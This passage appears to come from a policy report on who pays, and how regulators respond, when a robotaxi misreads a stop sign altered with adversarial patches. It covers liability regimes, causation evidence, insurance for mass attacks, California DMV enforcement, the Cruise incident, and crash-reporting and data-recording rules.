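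| Law | Who would normally pay first | Who else the cyclist or payer could pursue | What the cyclist must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (state law) | The developer or operator, or its insurer, after a settlement or judgment | The attacker, component makers and sometimes a city | Carelessness or a defect, damage, and proximate cause |
| European Union directive | The manufacturer | Makers of defective components, and the attacker under national law | A defect, damage, and a causal link, with the help of presumptions |
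| Great Britain | The vehicle's insurer | The developer, the operator or the attacker | That a vehicle driving itself at least partly caused the accident, and damage |
| Germany | The keeper, usually through its insurer | The manufacturer or the attacker | That the injury arose from the vehicle's operation, and damage |

### Proving what the patches did

Whoever wants to rely on the attack has to prove it. The British cyclist does not have to mention the patches. In Germany, the keeper would have to prove them to claim force majeure. An American developer may want to prove them so that a jury assigns much of the fault to the attacker. A European manufacturer gains less from proving them, because once a court finds the car defective, the attacker's role does not reduce the award.

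To show that the patches caused the misreading, an expert could rerun the approach many times with small changes in speed and light, with and without the patches. Let *p₁* be the proportion of runs in which the software misses the altered sign, and *p₀* the proportion in which it misses a clean one. If the patches never help the software recognise the sign, the probability that they made the difference in a particular failure is

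(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Suppose the software misses a sign altered with patches in 90 runs out of 100 and the clean sign in 5. The probability that the patches caused a miss is then about 94%, which is strong evidence against the attacker. If the software misses the altered sign in only 8 runs, the probability is 37.5%. The patches made a failure more likely, but the car would probably have missed the sign anyway. Civil courts in America and Britain generally require causation to be more likely than not, and the patches meet that standard only if they more than double the failure rate.

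This result helps to establish the attacker's responsibility, but not the developer's. To show that a defect caused the injury, the expert must leave the patches on and change the car. If a version that trusted its map would have stopped, the developer's design choice affected whether the car stopped. If every reasonable design would have failed too, the developer may not be liable, even though the patches did deceive the car. The expert must also test whether stopping at the line, or braking for the cyclist in time, would have prevented the injury.

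The company usually holds the data and software that these tests need, and the Tesla case shows how hard they can be to get. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that immediately after the collision, the car sent Tesla's servers a recording of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data.

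In 2024, the plaintiffs recovered the car's computer from the police and hired a hacker, who found the missing data in a copy of its contents, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the recording. Tesla later acknowledged in court that it had the data all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy". Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered it to repay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it.

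The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not extract the same data from a crash today. Future victims will therefore depend more on courts to make companies disclose their records. Under the European directive, courts presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence or when a vehicle lacks recording equipment that the law requires. These rules give companies a good reason to keep records, but nobody can recover camera images that were never saved.

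### Paying for a mass attack

Insurance works well when accidents are largely independent, because an insurer can predict roughly how many claims it will receive each year. An attack on shared software could produce thousands of claims in one afternoon. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that injures 1,000 people, at an average cost of $500,000. The expected cost is only $5 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $500 million at once. Collecting that much from premiums of $5 million a year would take a century, and nobody really knows whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 5%.

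Winkelman and colleagues warn that some attacks of this size may be uninsurable and could leave companies bankrupt and victims unpaid. They suggest that governments consider a reinsurance backstop, in which the state covers part of an insurer's losses above some threshold. The United States created a similar backstop for terrorism losses through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

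Matthew Channon of the University of Exeter and James Marson of Sheffield Hallam University have proposed more direct state support. According to Pinnace (2021), in *Who Pays if Self-Driving Cars Are Hacked?*, they concluded that current motor insurance could not cover the damage from a mass hack, and suggested that governments provide manufacturers with insurance to compensate the victims. The need may be greatest under a scheme like Britain's, which requires insurers to pay and forbids a general exclusion for hacking, because a large enough attack could bankrupt the insurers that are supposed to pay victims promptly.

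State insurance could also make manufacturers less careful, since taxpayers would bear the worst losses. A government could limit this by charging each manufacturer a premium that reflects how well it tests and updates its cars, and by recovering payments from any company that ignored a known weakness. The European directive lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably not funded by public revenue, for victims of defective products who cannot collect from anyone liable. A levy on automated vehicles would fit that preference better than a treasury guarantee.

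None of these proposals is certain to help the cyclist at the altered stop sign. One person sticking a few patches on a sign is not a mass attack, and a scheme limited to hacking might not cover altered signs. If the car was not defective and the attacker was never found, an American cyclist could be left with only their own insurance. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau already compensates people injured by untraced drivers. A fund for automated vehicles could likewise pay whenever an attacker is missing or has no money, however few people the attack injured.

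## Answering to regulators: permits, incident reports and security duties

A lawsuit over the altered stop sign could begin only after someone was hurt, and might take years. A regulator can demand answers even if the robotaxi runs the sign at an empty junction, and can take the cars off the road. But regulators get most of their information from the companies, and a company may not realise that an attack caused its car's error.

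### California's notice of noncompliance

In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn and found nobody to ticket, as Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, recounts. Since 1 July 2026, officers in the state have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's new rules for commercial fleets, sets out the procedure:

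1. An officer sees an apparent breach of the state's Vehicle Code or a local traffic rule.
2. The officer records the alleged violation, its date, time and location, the licence plate, and confirmation that the driving system was engaged. If the car seemed to endanger others, the officer can mark the notice for priority review.
3. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and may also hand it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to the company and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours.
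4. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 hours if it is marked for priority.
5. The DMV may then ask for more evidence, such as the car's speed, its braking and steering commands, and camera footage showing what it was tracking.

The notice carries no fine. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, pointed out that the notice replaces the penalties and points that human drivers face. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) adds that it is unclear what the DMV will do with a notice. The DMV told Jacobs that it may restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit if the company cannot fix the problem. That threat matters more to a large company than a traffic fine would, but it is vague, because no number of notices automatically leads to the loss of a permit,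 whereas human drivers can find out how many points will lose them their licence.

After a traffic stop, only the company has to send the notice of noncompliance to the DMV. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a company that misses the deadline can lose its permit, but the DMV would first have to find out that the notice existed.

### Permits and the power to restrict them

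A robotaxi company must complete at least 50,000 miles of driverless testing before it can carry the public without a driver. That is too few miles to establish a crash rate. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would average about 0.2 crashes over that distance, and a system that crashed three times as often would still have a 54% chance of completing the testing without a crash.

The DMV therefore has to rely more on the company's safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The company must also certify that it keeps its maps up to date and follows industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks. It signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury.

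Before April 2026, the DMV could respond to a problem only by suspending or revoking a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet. It can now order a company to run fewer cars, restrict the streets, hours or weather in which they run, or require a person on board.

The DMV must normally give 30 days' notice before imposing a restriction, but it can act at once if the cars pose an "imminent hazard" or the company has misrepresented safety information. The company can then ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days. The restriction stays in force in the meantime, and the DMV's director or another DMV official decides the case.

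### The Cruise case

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software misread the impact as a collision from the side, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned of the dragging from another agency. It received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that they had meant to rely on the video to show it, but that a poor internet connection interfered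 with the playback.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company stopped driverless service across the country. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a human driver in California.

In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, and $1.5 million to NHTSA, because its written crash reports had left out the dragging. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution. The fines came to about $2.1 million, but losing its permits and the regulators' trust cost the company far more. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis late that year.

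The software error was serious, but the DMV could judge it only after seeing the whole recording. A company can mislead a regulator without saying anything false by showing only part of the recording. California's rules now let the DMV demand sensor data and video after a crash, but they only require the car's dedicated recorder to cover the 30 seconds before impact. The dragging happened after impact, so a recorder that covered only the required 30 seconds would have missed it.

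The Cruise employees knew what they had left out, but a company whose car misread an altered stop sign might truthfully report a detection failure without suspecting an attack. Investigators therefore need both honest reports and enough data to find causes the company missed.

### Waymo's freeway bar and its recalls

The DMV used its power to act immediately when it barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November 2026. CBS News reports that the incidents that led to the ban happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's own corrections. To regain access, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The ban did not affect its service on surface streets, where the evidence for its safety is much stronger. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to choose between suspending the whole service and asking Waymo to leave the freeways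 voluntarily.

Recalls work at the national level. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and remedy it, and in California it must send the DMV a copy of the report the same day. For robotaxis the remedy is usually a software update. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses, and nearly 3,900 in June 2026 for entering closed ramps and construction zones. The Los Angeles Times also mentions a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles because some had driven into standing water.

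A regulator can seek a recall before any attack occurs. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after the 2015 Jeep experiment, even though no criminal was known to have used the weakness. That weakness involved a network connection, but a car that reliably misses stop signs marked with a known pattern of patches could pose just as unreasonable a risk.

### Texas and the United Kingdom

Texas decided who counts as the operator of a driverless vehicle before California did, but it requires less evidence from companies. A 2017 law treats the owner of an engaged driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, so police can ticket a company. Under a 2025 law, a company also needs state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. It must declare that its vehicles can obey traffic law, have a recording device and can reach a safe stop if the system fails. The state can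 restrict or suspend the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public, but it does not require a minimum number of test miles or a detailed safety case like California's.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, before a vehicle may drive itself, the government must authorise it and an "authorised self-driving entity", normally its manufacturer or developer, must take responsibility for how it drives. A robotaxi service with no one on board able to take over also needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys. If a vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the regulator can fine the company, order it to correct the problem or make amends, or suspend the authorisation.

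The Act requires safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A careful human would have stopped at the altered stop sign, so the company could not show that the car met this standard just by explaining that the patches deceived its software.

The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold it, with a more serious offence if someone dies or is badly injured as a result. The person the company nominates to answer for its information can also be prosecuted. Had Britain's law applied to Cruise, the person in charge of its disclosures would have been answerable for them along with the company. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to prevent more of them, without assigning blame. But the government does not plan to have the full scheme working until the second half of 2027.

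### Federal crash reports and the missing miles

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report crashes in which an automated system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. For driverless vehicles, a company has five days to report any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, deploys an airbag, requires a tow truck or involves a vehicle hitting a person outside a car. The crash with the cyclist would qualify. A company that fails to report truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

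The order also covers crashes in which the vehicle made no contact but its driving may have contributed, such as the one near the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo's safety comparisons leave these crashes out.

Earlier versions of the order covered crashes with any property damage. Since June 2025, companies have had to report a less serious crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. They file these reports monthly. The new threshold is closer to the one for police reports, which should make comparisons with human drivers easier. But it also means a fall in reports after June 2025 does not necessarily reflect safer driving.

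It could also hide some attacks. If a phantom object makes a robotaxi brake and the car behind bumps it lightly, the company may no longer have to report the crash. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because they would add to companies' work. It estimates that reporting now takes the whole industry 19,208 hours a year, or about ten full-time employees, so there seems to be room for a limited requirement. Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

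Companies also have no national duty to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so outsiders usually cannot calculate crash rates from crash counts. Among other problems, Teoh and colleagues note that the federal data do not distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. The researchers also consider their method of reading every crash narrative unsustainable as fleets grow.

California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) now require commercial fleets to report each vehicle's mileage quarterly, with the first reports due by 30 September 2026. The figures will help outside researchers only if the state publishes them, and they cover only California.

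### Whether any form records deception

None of California's forms for noncompliance notices or stranded vehicles has a field for suspected deception of sensors. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Template* has fields for a description of the driving and whether it merits priority, but not for the condition of nearby signs. An officer who watches a robotaxi pass a readable stop sign may have no reason to inspect the sign. The DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* has codes for blocking emergency vehicles and stopping on railway tracks, but a company would have to report outside interference under "other" and explain it in a narrative. The omission is strange because activists were disabling robotaxis with traffic cones in 2023.

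The federal crash form does not appear to have a field for deception either. A company could report suspected deception in the narrative, but the narrative is one of only three parts of the form that it may ask NHTSA to keep confidential, so other companies with the same weakness might never see the warning.

California requires one report that could reveal phantom objects. Companies must record hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, along with the type of object the car's software identified. But this duty applies only to vehicles under a testing permit, so it ends when the vehicles enter commercial service and become more attractive targets for attackers.

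A simple improvement would be to add a box marked "suspected interference with signs or sensors", with options for "yes", "no" and "not examined". Without the last option, a blank field could be mistaken for evidence that there was no attack. The notices already give coordinates precise to about 11 metres, so the DMV could look for several violations at the same junction and send someone to inspect the sign.

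### Security approval under UN rules

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of selling vehicles in the European Union and several other markets, though not in the United States. The manufacturer must first obtain a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a system for managing security risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must then assess the risks, reduce them and test its protections. After approval, it must monitor attacks, report to the authority at least once a year, and be able to analyse attempted and successful attacks.

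It is less clear whether this covers attacks that never enter the car's network. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats" to electrical or electronic components. Its list of threats includes false satellite-positioning messages and interference with sensors, so a laser aimed at a lidar fits fairly well. The list does not mention patches on a stop sign, which send no signal to the car. The manufacturer must consider any other relevant risk, so an authority could ask for tests with altered signs, but the regulation does not specifically require them.

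Many of the regulation's protections, such as checking that a message is authentic, also suit network traffic better than road signs.

According to APTA, the American public-transport association, a UN working party has drafted a broader global regulation for automated driving systems, and NHTSA sought comments on it until 10 March 2026. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to present a safety case, pass audits and tests, and monitor their vehicles in service. An altered sign could count as a foreseeable road condition that the car must handle, whether or not it is also considered a cyber-attack.

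A safety case could still omit altered signs. California requires safety cases to cover both "safety of the intended function", meaning hazards that arise without a malfunction, and cybersecurity. But ISO 21448, the main international standard for the former, excludes cybersecurity threats, and a security team may concentrate on network intruders. Regulators could close this gap by requiring every safety case to include tests with altered signs, false lidar returns and misleading text, and to name the person responsible for those tests.

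### What an investigator would need

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that logs events such as the system being switched on or starting an emergency manoeuvre. The log can show whether the system was driving, but an investigator looking for an adversarial perturbation also needs the sensor data and a record of how the software interpreted it.

| Record | What it would help establish |
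|---|---|
| Original camera frames, lidar points and radar returns, with exact times | Whether the scene contained patches, false points or other oddities |
| Each sensor's detections and confidence scores, before and after fusion | Where the false reading began and whether another sensor contradicted it |
| The map version and the car's estimated position | Whether the car should have expected a stop sign |
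| The planned paths, the commands sent to the brakes and any messages from remote staff | Whether the misreading changed what the car did |
| The exact software version, in a form that others can run | Whether the same input causes the same error again |
| Recordings of other cars passing the same place | Whether the failures began when somebody altered the sign |

California requires autonomous vehicles to record sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. Thirty seconds is easily enough to cover a vehicle's approach to an altered sign. But the rules do not clearly require the original full-resolution images, and compression can remove the fine detail of some adversarial perturbations.

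More seriously, only a collision triggers the requirement. If one successful deception in 50 causes a crash, as in the earlier illustration, the company may discard the recordings of the other 49. It cannot keep everything, since a car with sensors producing one gigabyte a second would generate about 58 terabytes in a 16-hour day. The company could instead save a short recording whenever the camera misses a sign that is on the map, two sensors disagree strongly, or the car brakes hard for an object that then disappears.

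Comparing recordings from different cars would make them much more useful. Suppose robotaxis miss an ordinary stop sign once in 10,000 passes, and 40 of them pass a particular sign each day. The chance of two or more independent misses there on the same day is about 1 in 128,000. If two misses in a day triggered an alarm, a city with 10,000 such signs would have a false alarm roughly every 13 days, which is rare enough for someone to inspect the sign each time. The cause might be leaves or low sun, but the sign would need attention anyway.

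The regulator should be able to verify the recordings without relying on the company's word. The company could send it a cryptographic hash of each file soon after saving it. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one pixel would almost certainly produce a different code. The regulator could later check that nobody had edited the recording since the hash was made, without storing the video. If the company deleted the file, the regulator could not recover it from the hash, but would know that it had existed and could ask what happened to it.
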